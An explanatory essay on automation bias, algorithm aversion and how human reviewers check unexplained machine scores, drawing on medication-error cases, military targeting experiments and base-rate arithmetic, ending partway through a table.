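# Uncritical trust in computer outputs, and why unexplained machine judgments are hard to check for exceptions

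## The task of checking a machine's judgment

Hospitals, child protection agencies and armies use decision-support systems, software that recommends or ranks options while a person, called the reviewer, formally decides whether to act on its output. The output is often a score, a number or label that the machine gives to a case, such as a 90% chance that a building is military. Many scores arrive unexplained, without the inputs, reasons or sources that led to them. Psychologists and engineers have studied reviewers for decades and found that they err in opposite directions. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is the better guide. Both cause harm in exceptions, the cases in which a usually reliable tool is wrong for a reason that somebody could in principle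 find.

*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, published by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) in September 2016, describes a Canadian hospital case that shows how brief the chance to check a computer's output can be. An elderly patient was admitted with new seizures, and the orders included 300 mg of Dilantin, an anticonvulsant, every evening. Before the pharmacy closed, a staff member began entering the order so that nurses could get the drug overnight from an automated cabinet on the ward. The pharmacy computer searched by the first three letters of a drug's name. The staff member typed "dil", was interrupted, and on returning picked 300 mg of diltiazem from the list, a heart drug that lowers blood pressure and slows the pulse.

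On the ward, staff had copied the order correctly by hand onto the patient's medication record, and a nurse had countersigned it. The nurse who went to the cabinet noticed that the record and the cabinet's screen did not match, and trusted the screen. By the next morning the patient had very low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat, and staff found the mistake.

The nurse noticed that the screen and the handwriting disagreed, which is usually the hard part, but didn't check the prescriber's order, which would have settled the matter. ISMP adds that people who use such devices tend to forget how much of the information in them was typed in by a person. The screen was wrong because of a human error, and the nurse trusted it over another person's correct handwriting because it came from a machine.

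Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada* (2016), a commentary on the same incident, describes how a physician misread "U-100", a label for the strength of insulin, as a dose of 100 units. The dose surprised the nurse, who scanned the patient's wristband and the drug, checked the electronic record, found that everything agreed, and gave the injection. Still uneasy, the nurse then looked at the patient's earlier records, which showed a dose of 10 units, and treated the patient in time. Verifying an output means checking it against evidence that does not come from the tool itself. The scans and the electronic record only repeated the physician's entry, so consulting more screens would not have helped much.

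### Is the tool good, and is this case an exception?

A reviewer has to judge how often the tool is right in cases like this one, and whether this case is an exception. Other people can answer the first question in advance, using trials and past records. Only evidence about the case itself bears on the second.

People easily go from believing that a machine is usually right to believing that it is right in a particular case. Dispensing cabinets are usually right, but this gave the nurse little help in choosing between the screen and the record, because handwritten records that a second person has checked are usually right too. Whole organisations can make the same mistake. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) retells the case of the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Officials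 trusted the software when they should have investigated each account. They had substantial evidence that the system was making errors, but still preferred the unlikely theory that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

The standard vocabulary for this task comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and ask how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Besides matching the system's overall ability, trust needs what they call specificity, which means that it should track the particular function in use and change when the situation changes what the machine can do. A reviewer may know a system's overall record and still badly misjudge one of its functions on an unusual night.

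Warranted trust is reliance that matches how often the tool is right in similar cases. Uncritical trust, a phrase that the US Army has applied to its Patriot missile units, is acting on an output without asking whether it is right in this case. Distrust is discounting an output because a machine produced it. Lee and See give examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

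### Why curing one failure need not cure the other

A machine's recommendation may be right or wrong, and a reviewer may follow or overrule it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer overrules the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Sound reliance | Under-reliance, the typical result of distrust |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance, the typical result of uncritical trust | Sound overruling |

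The two failures sit in different rows, so a reviewer can get better at one while getting worse at the other. Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 90 cases out of 100. A reviewer who always follows it makes 10 mistakes, all of them over-reliance. A supervisor then urges more scepticism, and the reviewer starts overruling 20 recommendations in every 100, with no means of telling the good ones from the bad. On average 18 of those 20 were right. Over-reliance has dropped from 10 cases to 8, under-reliance has risen from none to 18, and total mistakes have gone from 10 to 26. A supervisor who counts only the wrong recommendations that got through will see an improvement. (If following wrong advice kills somebody and overruling right advice costs an afternoon, this may even be a good bargain. But somebody ought to choose it knowingly.)

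In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated quantities from images, first alone and then with a chatbot's advice. The advice came with a disclaimer, with its uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally failed to make people's reliance more appropriate. Explanations can instead increase reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to be meaningful.

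Matching the remedy to whether people trust too little or too much looks more promising. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people with low trust in a language-model assistant rejected its right advice 65.1% of the time, and people with high trust followed its wrong advice 56.4% of the time. When the researchers had the assistant argue for its answer when trust was low and against it when trust was high, the two rates fell to 44.4% and 42.4%. This is a real gain, but both rates are still above 40%. The exact numbers are weak evidence about what happens outside the laboratory. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments of this kind and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks they had no stake in.

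Their review also shows that the four outcomes leave out the reviewer's own opinion before the advice arrived. Someone who follows right advice may have weighed it well or may already have held the same opinion, so cases where person and machine agree from the start don't show whether the person can tell good advice from bad. For that reason, many recent studies make people answer before they see the advice and then count only the disagreements. They measure how often people who began wrong move to right advice, and how often people who began right hold out against wrong advice. The nurse at the cabinet, for example, had the right drug on the record but gave it up.

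### When the machine says nothing

A reviewer makes a commission error by following a machine's wrong advice, and an omission error by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The four outcomes do not cover omission errors, since the machine gives no advice to accept or refuse. A reviewer can easily take the absence of an alarm as a finding that nothing is wrong.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that a computer aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to gauges and map positions, and half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44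 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments on the same display contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

The aid's mistakes were not a reason to remove it. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. The aid was 94% reliable, but the students estimated about 81%. They followed its mistakes even though they underestimated its reliability, so asking reviewers how much they trust a tool is a poor way to predict how they will use it. Raees and Papangelis reach the same conclusion about trust ratings in general.

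In a second experiment, Skitka's group taught some students about both commission and omission errors. These students made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 among students with ordinary training, but the teaching did not change their omission errors. Putting the word "Verify" on the screen beside each instruction affected neither kind of error.

Omission errors are closely tied to complacency, which ISMP describes as watching a technology less often or less carefully because one has little suspicion of error. This is partly sensible, since nobody can check everything and a tool with a good record is the obvious place to save effort. But people check less as the record improves, so they pay the least attention where a failure would be most surprising.

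### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this is more than a matter of lazy reviewers. She wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where computers had taken over routine control and a human operator handled the rest. Designers automate what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the rare and abnormal events. These take more skill than routine work, but operators develop that skill by doing the routine work. Operators who only watch lose their timing, find it hard to recall knowledge they no longer use, and have no current picture of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to build up that picture, but someone who must suddenly take over has no time to do so.

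Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

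She argues that if an organisation brings in a computer because human judgment is not adequate for a decision, the human monitor has no good basis for saying which of the computer's decisions to accept. She calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". She also notes that if a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even where a less intelligible method would work better. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot trace back through the steps to find where the disagreement starts.

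A reviewer of machine recommendations is in a somewhat better position than Bainbridge's operators, who monitored a running plant, because every case passes through the reviewer's hands. This is an advantage only if the reviewer forms a view of each case. A reviewer who mainly approves recommendations is also monitoring, and loses practice in the same way. Organisations that are happy with their current reviewers have a further reason to worry. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators could not be expected to have.

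### Checks that are cheap and checks that are impossible

Some outputs are easy to check. A reviewer can look up a citation and see whether the document exists and supports the claim, and anyone can add up a column of figures again. The drug name on the cabinet's screen was also easy to check, because there was a written order to compare it with. When a false citation gets through, the reviewer was careless or rushed, and more time, better habits and some accountability will help. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied less on bad advice when checking it was more worthwhile.

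A reviewer cannot check a risk score by adding it up again. Suppose a tool gives a building a 90% chance of being military. If the building turns out to be civilian, the score may still have been right, because about ten of every hundred buildings with an accurate 90% score are civilian. The reviewer has to work out whether this building is one of the civilian ones, and the score is the same for all hundred. Sometimes the truth never comes out. If an agency takes a child from home because of a high score, nobody will ever see what would have happened had the child stayed. Even a conscientious reviewer who has only the score and is told to use independent judgment can only accept every score or overrule some on a hunch.

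Information given with an output can move it from one group to the other, but not everything that looks like a reason will. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) finds that explanations have rarely led people to agree with right advice and disagree with wrong advice. It singles out explanations that list which features of a case counted most. Such a list describes how the machine weighed the case, but a reviewer can read all of it without learning whether the child is in danger. One experiment cited in *Is That Clear?* found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, while sources helped them reject the wrong ones.

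Sometimes one added fact is enough to let people catch an error. Patient Safety Solutions argues that every drug order should state what the drug is for. If "seizures" had been printed beside "diltiazem", the pharmacy worker and the nurse could each have noticed that the drug did not fit the illness.

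## Which way people err: trusting too much or too little

Military crews have killed people by trusting computers too little and by trusting them too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In 2003 Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft that their computers had wrongly classified as threats, killing three airmen.

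Anyone training such crews needs to know which error to expect. Accidents are a poor guide, because nobody counts the times a crew was right to doubt the computer or right to follow it. Researchers have therefore run experiments, but the results appear to conflict. In one, people abandoned correct judgments about whom to kill because of a robot's random remarks. In another, Israeli military personnel trusted a targeting system less than they trusted human analysts.

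### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 Americans online. Each participant controlled a simulated armed drone that visited 12 places. At each place, they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall which mark it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again, then either fired a missile or withdrew.

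Before starting, participants saw pictures of children and of the ruins left by a drone strike. The researchers also told them that enemies left alive would harm civilians, so participants could not avoid harm by never firing. The robot introduced itself as a program that could process such images but could make mistakes. It actually processed no images, and it contradicted the person in half of the rounds and agreed in the other half, regardless of whether the person was right.

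When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% of the time online. In the laboratory, 72.1% of first answers were right, but in the rounds where the robot disagreed, only 53.8% of final answers were. Online the figures were 65.0% and 41.3%. UC Merced's announcement, *Study* (2024), describes this as a fall from about 70% to about 50%. The rounding is fair but easy to misread, because the fall happened only in the half of the rounds where the robot disagreed. In the other half people almost always kept their answer, so laboratory accuracy over all rounds probably fell to about 63%.

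The robot's agreement also raised people's confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though its answers were no better than chance. Such agreement is evidence that a reviewer is right only if the machine is more accurate than chance.

People's belief that the robot was better at the task helps explain why they gave way so often. In the online experiment they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Someone who believes that, and is unsure of their own answer, is being sensible when they defer. People also took their own evidence into account. In the laboratory, those who held out against the robot had started out 66% confident on average, and those who gave in had started at 49%. Their mistake was to believe the robot was better, when they had almost nothing to base that on. The robot had agreed with them in a practice round, and after that nobody told them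 whether any answer was right. A person who is right 72% of the time should expect a robot that disagrees at random to be right in only about 28% of the disagreements.

The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid on the screen and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box. The second figure is more worrying because most decision-support systems look more like the text box.

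### Spotting aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Respondents used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback on whether they were right, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to look.

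After answering, the respondent usually received advice and could change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing. They randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong.

Respondents changed their answer 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the rate depended on how much the person knew about AI, which the researchers measured with a quiz and with questions about coding, news and everyday use. People with the least background switched 20% of the time, those with somewhat more switched 25% of the time, and those with the most switched 16% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overrate what they know. They think people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust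 it too readily, and people who know a lot judge better when to rely on it.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. The researchers counted every changed answer, whether the person dropped a mistake or a correct answer, so switching could peak where errors do not. The falling end of the curve also depends on rather few people, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 and the highest score was near 0.9.

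The 23% isn't directly comparable with Holbrook's figures. Holbrook and colleagues counted reversals only where the robot disagreed, while the 23% is a share of all rounds in the aircraft survey. That survey had two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so the advice contradicted the first answer in about half of the rounds. If hardly anyone drops an answer that the adviser has just confirmed, then 23% of all rounds is about 46% of the disagreements. That is still below Holbrook's 58% and 67%, but much closer to them than 23% is.

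### The cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, enough of the aircraft was visible for a person to check the answer. When an AI adviser was wrong in these rounds, cadets changed their answer to match it 8.3% of the time, and the survey group did so 18.2% of the time. These rates allow for differences in sex, age, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of AI.

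The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference among the 702 members of the public. Paying attention to testing gained the cadets nothing in this experiment, because both advisers were right half the time. A commander would want soldiers to have this habit in a unit where test records reflect how reliable an adviser is.

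Kahn and colleagues think military training probably produced the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered for the study, and fewer than half of those invited finished it. They answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, and chatbots became an ordinary tool in between. The cadets were also better at telling aircraft apart. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would give. People who cannot tell aircraft apart cannot check an answer, even one that is checkable in principle. Adjusting for practice scores deals with some of this, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets' low rate also comes from only 20 rounds in which a cadet followed wrong advice.

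#### The 45% "aversion" figure

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. These figures don't support that conclusion because they don't measure aversion.

The researchers counted as aversion every round in which the AI's advice was right and the person did not change their answer. This included rounds in which the person was right from the start and the AI agreed.

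The totals support this. The 702 members of the public each played five easy rounds, 3,510 in all, and an AI adviser appeared in about 45% of rounds, or about 1,580. The researchers' count for the public covers 1,592 rounds, so it includes practically every easy round with an AI adviser, even those where person and machine agreed. The advice was right in about half of these, some 796 rounds, and the researchers counted 718 of those as aversion. In many of the 718, the person had already been right, so the figure doesn't mean that people refused correct advice nine times out of ten.

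Kahn and colleagues concede that the measure is a proxy, and that it cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. A further problem is that a reviewer who agrees with the machine has not rejected its advice. Without a count of the rounds in which people began with a wrong answer, we cannot tell from these figures how often either group turned down help it needed.

The comparison of 8.3% with 18.2% is still valid, since a person who switched to a wrong answer did defer to the machine. If anything, both rates are too low, because they include rounds in which the person started with the same wrong answer as the machine and so could not switch to it.

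### Experiments in which people held back

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closest to real targeting work. They built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system that armed forces use to pick targets, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The difference was greatest for strikes that would cause heavy civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

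A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, describes the added detail as three pieces of source data for each strike. Approval evidently depended on a good deal besides the evidence. The same reader notes that people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives.

This work is important, and Shereshevsky is right to complain that lawyers and ethicists have repeated, without testing it, the claim that soldiers will rubber-stamp machine targets. But the researchers compared trust in a machine with trust in a human analyst, and a person can trust both too much. Suppose that only 50 of 100 proposed targets are genuine, and that officers approve 70 on a human analyst's recommendation and 60 on a machine's. By this measure they are averse to the machine, yet they still approve at least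 ten strikes on its recommendation that they should have refused. An approval rate does not measure how often officers are wrong. Officers may also be right to hesitate to accept a machine's recommendation when many civilians would die, in which case it is unfair to call their reluctance a bias.

The same caution applies to the finding about detail. The gap may have closed because officers who see more of the evidence judge better, or only because they feel better about approving.

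*Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (U.S. Army, 2019) describes an online game that Army scientists adapted from the prisoner's dilemma, in which players choose in each round whether to cooperate with the others or betray them. An AI offered a suggestion in every round, and in one version its suggestions were always the best possible. Players went against the AI in two-thirds of their decisions, however many errors it made. Those who said beforehand that they knew the game well used the AI least, and they scored significantly worse than players who had claimed to know less.

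The title is slightly stronger than the experiment supports. Players had to open the advice themselves, as a driver has to switch on a navigation system, so the results group people who never looked at the advice with people who looked and disagreed. The players were members of the public who had accepted an invitation to play, and no lives were at stake, even in the story. The finding that carries over is that the people most certain they did not need help were wrong.

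In an Australian study, warnings and visible evidence seem to have eliminated the machine's influence. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested 81 trainee officers, who each controlled a simulated remote gun that protected a patrol. Each officer watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached, and decided whether to shoot. Their orders were to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those that image-recognition software draws around objects, and some of these labels were wrong.

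The labels made no statistically significant difference, right or wrong. What the stranger was carrying did. In one series of clips trainees made many more mistakes when he held a camera than when he held a rifle, which means that they shot people they should have spared. A correct label ought to have helped there, and had no measurable effect. (With 81 people and wide margins of error, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.)

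### Why the results differ

The experiments share a subject but differ in almost everything that might make a person defer.

| Experiment | Who took part | What they knew about the machine | Could they check the answer? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Students and online volunteers | It admitted it could be wrong | No, they had only a memory | Gave way in most disagreements |
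| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Thoroughly tested, or still in testing | In the easier rounds, within 10 seconds | Switched in 23% of rounds |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | The same | Yes, in the rounds that count | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | It imitated a real targeting system | Only through the detail on the screen | Approved fewer strikes on its word |
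| U.S. Army | Online players | Its accuracy varied between versions | Partly, by working out the game | Mostly ignored it |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | The researchers warned that labels could be wrong | Yes, by looking | No measurable effect |

Whether people could check the answer explains more than anything else in the table. In both the drone experiment and the Australian one, participants heard that the machine could be wrong. The drone pilots followed it and the Australian trainees ignored it, so the warning cannot explain the difference. The trainees could see the rifle or the camera for themselves, while the drone pilots had only their memory of a symbol they had seen for half a second. Telling people that a tool is fallible gives them a reason to check it, but this helps little if they have nothing to check it against.

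In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer account of the Australian work, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues likewise conclude only that the labels had no influence in fairly simple situations where people felt sure of what they saw. An office reviewer who receives a 90% score for a distant building is in a position much more like that of the drone pilots.

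In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 American cadets a moral question with no factual answer to check. The cadets had worked for three months with an assistant, either a robot or a human. They then faced an invented war in which they had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians, on a scale of five options. After the assistant recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, 30 cadets changed their answer. The assistant then recommended the opposite, sparing civilians at the cost of more soldiers, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Robot and human advisers had almost the same effect, so the cadets don't seem to have been deferring to machines in particular. They seem to have had no settled answer and to have followed whichever consideration they had heard last. Some of the changes may have been ordinary second thoughts, though, because the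 study had no group that answered three times without advice.

Shereshevsky attributes aversion to the stakes, citing research suggesting that people hesitate to rely on machines when the risks are high, as they are in targeting. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Holbrook's participants also believed the stakes were grave, at least within the simulation, yet they deferred to the machine. In both experiments, though, people resisted the machine more when its advice pointed towards killing. Holbrook's participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, and the Israeli personnel were most reluctant to act on the machine's advice where civilians would die. If that holds in the field, reviewers will be better at stopping a machine's wrongful strikes than at noticing when it has wrongly cleared a threat. But as the *Vincennes* showed, a crew who think they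 are under attack may err towards firing.

Time pressure explains less than one might expect. Holbrook's participants could look at the unmarked photograph for as long as they liked, yet they deferred more than anyone else. In the aircraft survey, people switched more in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined a shorter look with better-hidden features, so the effect of having less time is hard to separate from the effect of not being able to see the features.

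Confidence in one's own judgment, whether or not it comes from training, can protect people from a bad tool or keep them from using a good one. In the aircraft survey, people who got every practice round right followed an AI adviser less often than people who got none right (18% of rounds against more than 25%). Their confidence had some basis, because they had just learned how good they were. In the Army's game, people rated their own familiarity before anyone had tested them, and those who rated themselves highest rejected good advice and did worse as a result. Reviewers can't know whether their confidence is helping or hurting without some record of how often they are right.

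### Good tools make less watchful reviewers

More accurate tools do not lead people to check more carefully. A 2016 review of automation bias research by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently highly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This fits the research on complacency, since seeing a tool fail now and then reminds people to check it.

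The finding does not mean that armies should prefer worse tools. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and an alert reviewer catches 12 of the mistakes, so eight get through. With a better tool that is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, only two mistakes get through, even if the reviewer has stopped looking and catches neither. Problems arise when the army counts that reviewer as an extra safeguard, or uses the tool where it is wrong more often than expected.

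In the military drone and aircraft studies, the advice was no better than chance and people made only 10 or 12 decisions, so they could not get used to a machine that is nearly always right. The cadets' 8.3% is a first-day rate, and there is good reason to expect a higher one after six months with a tool that has seldom been wrong.

Failure has the reverse effect. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people's distrust grew after they saw a system fail, even one that was normally highly reliable. So the same unit could trust its software too much for a year and then, after one notorious mistake, trust it too little for several months. Soldiers may have no general tendency to err in one direction.

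### What a simulation cannot show about war

Participants in all these experiments knew that no lives were at stake. Holbrook and colleagues tried to address this, and their participants said they had taken the task seriously, but the researchers still warn that it did not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats and was not particularly stressful. Fear, exhaustion and the death of friends could make a soldier rely too heavily on a machine or ignore it, and surveys cannot show which. Three of the four experiments with military participants tested cadets or trainee officers, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and mid-career officers, who may behave differently.

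People also behave better when they know that someone is watching. A commenter on Schneier's post asked whether the Israeli participants would have made the same choices outside a study, given press reports that operators in Gaza approved some of a machine's targets in as little as 20 seconds. The published results cannot answer this question. An officer in a research project on AI and targeting can guess what the project is about, and does not face the queue of targets that the same officer would have on a night shift.

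The number of targets awaiting review matters a great deal. Shereshevsky contrasts, for example, a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with a system that produces fifty a day. A reviewer willing to investigate one doubtful target may not have time to investigate fifty. Shereshevsky also argues that with enough targets on offer, even reviewers who judge every one correctly could approve far more destruction than before, a danger that research on trust would miss. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armies have often held back because they could not find or strike everything. He says this second argument is theoretical.

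The experiments also tested people individually, whereas an army operates through orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, harm will follow even if no individual operator is biased. Testing those operators one by one might show that they are sceptical. The aircraft studies did not test omission errors either, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

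The hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment is how mistakes are discovered or missed. An experimenter knows which photograph had which mark and can count the mistakes, but after a strike there may be nobody to count them. Holbrook and colleagues note that armies have sometimes assumed that the people they killed were combatants unless someone proved otherwise. Under that rule, a tool's wrong targets are recorded as correct, which gives anyone who later reviews its record a false reason to trust it.

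## What an unexplained score leaves out

Suppose an army does keep an honest record and knows exactly how often its tool has been right. A reviewer with that record and an unexplained score still can't tell whether the building on the screen is an exception. The following example uses invented figures to show why, but the same arithmetic works with real ones.

### What a flag means

A city has 10,000 buildings, and 200 of them are military. The army runs a tool over pictures of the whole city to flag military buildings. The tool flags 180 of the 200 military buildings and 196 (2%) of the 9,800 civilian buildings.

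The company that sells the tool could truthfully say that it finds 90% of military buildings and clears 98% of civilian ones. But only 180 of the 376 buildings the tool has flagged are military, or 48%, so a commander who struck every flagged building would hit more civilian buildings than military ones. Many buyers would miss this because they would take the company's figures to mean that a flagged building is almost certainly military.

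The reason is the base rate, the share of all buildings that are military, which here is 2%. There are 49 civilian buildings for every military one, so even a small error rate on the civilian buildings produces many false flags. With the same error rates, the tool would do far better in a garrison town where 5,000 of the 10,000 buildings are military. It would flag 4,500 military buildings and 100 civilian ones, so a flag would be right 98% of the time. A reviewer who learned to trust flags in the garrison town and then moved to the city would trust them too much, despite having plenty of experience with the tool.

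A single accuracy figure doesn't help either. The tool classifies 97.8% of the city's buildings correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would get 98% right.

A flag usually appears when a score passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. With a stricter threshold, the tool might flag 140 military buildings and 28 civilian ones. Its flags would then be right 83% of the time, but it would miss 60 military buildings instead of 20. The reviewer sees the same red box on the screen under either setting.

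Where to put the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) give a rule for radiologists, which is to act when the odds are higher than the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so a 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. If a commander thinks that destroying a civilian building is four times as bad as sparing a military one, the odds must be above 4 to 1, a chance of 80%. If it is 20 times as bad, the chance must be above 95%, and a score of 90% does not justify a strike even when the score is perfectly accurate. A tool that prints "military" for everything above 50% treats the two mistakes as equally bad, possibly without anyone having decided that they are.

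Besides a threshold, an unexplained score can leave out which claims it covers. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary on a report it commissioned about military software, gives a sample output. It states with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. The output contains three claims and a recommendation but only one number. If "enemy", "tank" and "threat" were each 95% likely and independent, all three would hold about 86% of the time. But the 85% might equally describe only how closely the vehicle's outline matches the tanks in the training data, with hostility assumed. A reviewer who doubts one of the three claims can't tell how much of the 85% depends on it.

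### What 90% means

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) defines a forecaster as calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, the outcome should occur in 90% of the cases given a 90% chance. Of a hundred buildings with a calibrated score of 90% for being military, ten are civilian, and those ten have the same score as the other ninety.

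Calibration is worth requiring, but it guarantees less than it seems to. If 2% of a city's buildings have the problem a tool predicts, the tool could score every building at 2% and be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone tell which buildings are at higher risk.

A tool can also be calibrated overall but badly wrong for a recognisable kind of building. Suppose it scores a hundred buildings as 90% likely to be military, and 90 of them are. Of the hundred, 80 stand alone in open country, and 78 of those are military. The other 20 are in crowded streets, and only 12 of those are military. A reviewer looking at a building in a crowded street should therefore read the 90% as 60%, but will not know this unless somebody has counted the two groups separately.

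Calibration can also fail when the tool is used in a new place. Suppose the company calibrated it where half of all buildings were military, so the odds that a building was military were 1 to 1 before seeing a picture. A score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, then means that the picture multiplied the odds by nine. In a district where one building in ten is military, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same picture raises them to 1 to 1. The true chance is 50%, but the screen still shows 90%.

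A reviewer who knows nothing about two buildings except that one scored 90% and the other 10% would be foolish to treat them alike. Some psychologists once doubted that a frequency could tell anyone anything about an individual. Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. He was right that belonging to a group doesn't settle what one person will do, and the difficulty with scores starts when the reviewer knows something else about the building.

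### Ambulances outside the building

The tool gives a building a 90% chance of being military but no explanation. The reviewer has a live picture of the street and sees several ambulances parked at the door. We assume that the score is calibrated and that this sight is 50 times as likely at a civilian site as at a military one.

If the ambulances played no part in the score, the reviewer should combine the two pieces of evidence like this:

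1. A 90% chance is odds of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9 to 1, that the building is military.
2. The ambulances are 50 times likelier at a civilian site, so the odds shrink by a factor of 50, and 9 ÷ 50 = 0.18.
3. Odds of 0.18 to 1 are a chance of 0.18 ÷ 1.18, or about 15%.

If the tool had already counted the ambulances, the reviewer should not adjust the 90% for them. The rest of the evidence must then have given odds of 450 to 1 for the score to stay at 90%. Under the commander's four-to-one rule, the reviewer should approve the strike at 90% and refuse it at 15%.

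The tool may also have counted something related to the ambulances, such as a hospital sign on the roof. Most buildings with hospital signs have ambulances, so the ambulances then add less information. If, once the sign is known, ambulances are only five times as likely at a civilian site as at a military one, the odds fall from 9 to 1.8. Or the tool may have registered the ambulances only as vehicles, and treated a row of parked vehicles as evidence of military activity. If that tripled the odds, the reviewer must first undo it, which leaves 3 to 1, and then divide by 50.

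| What the tool did with the ambulances | Odds that the building is military | Chance |
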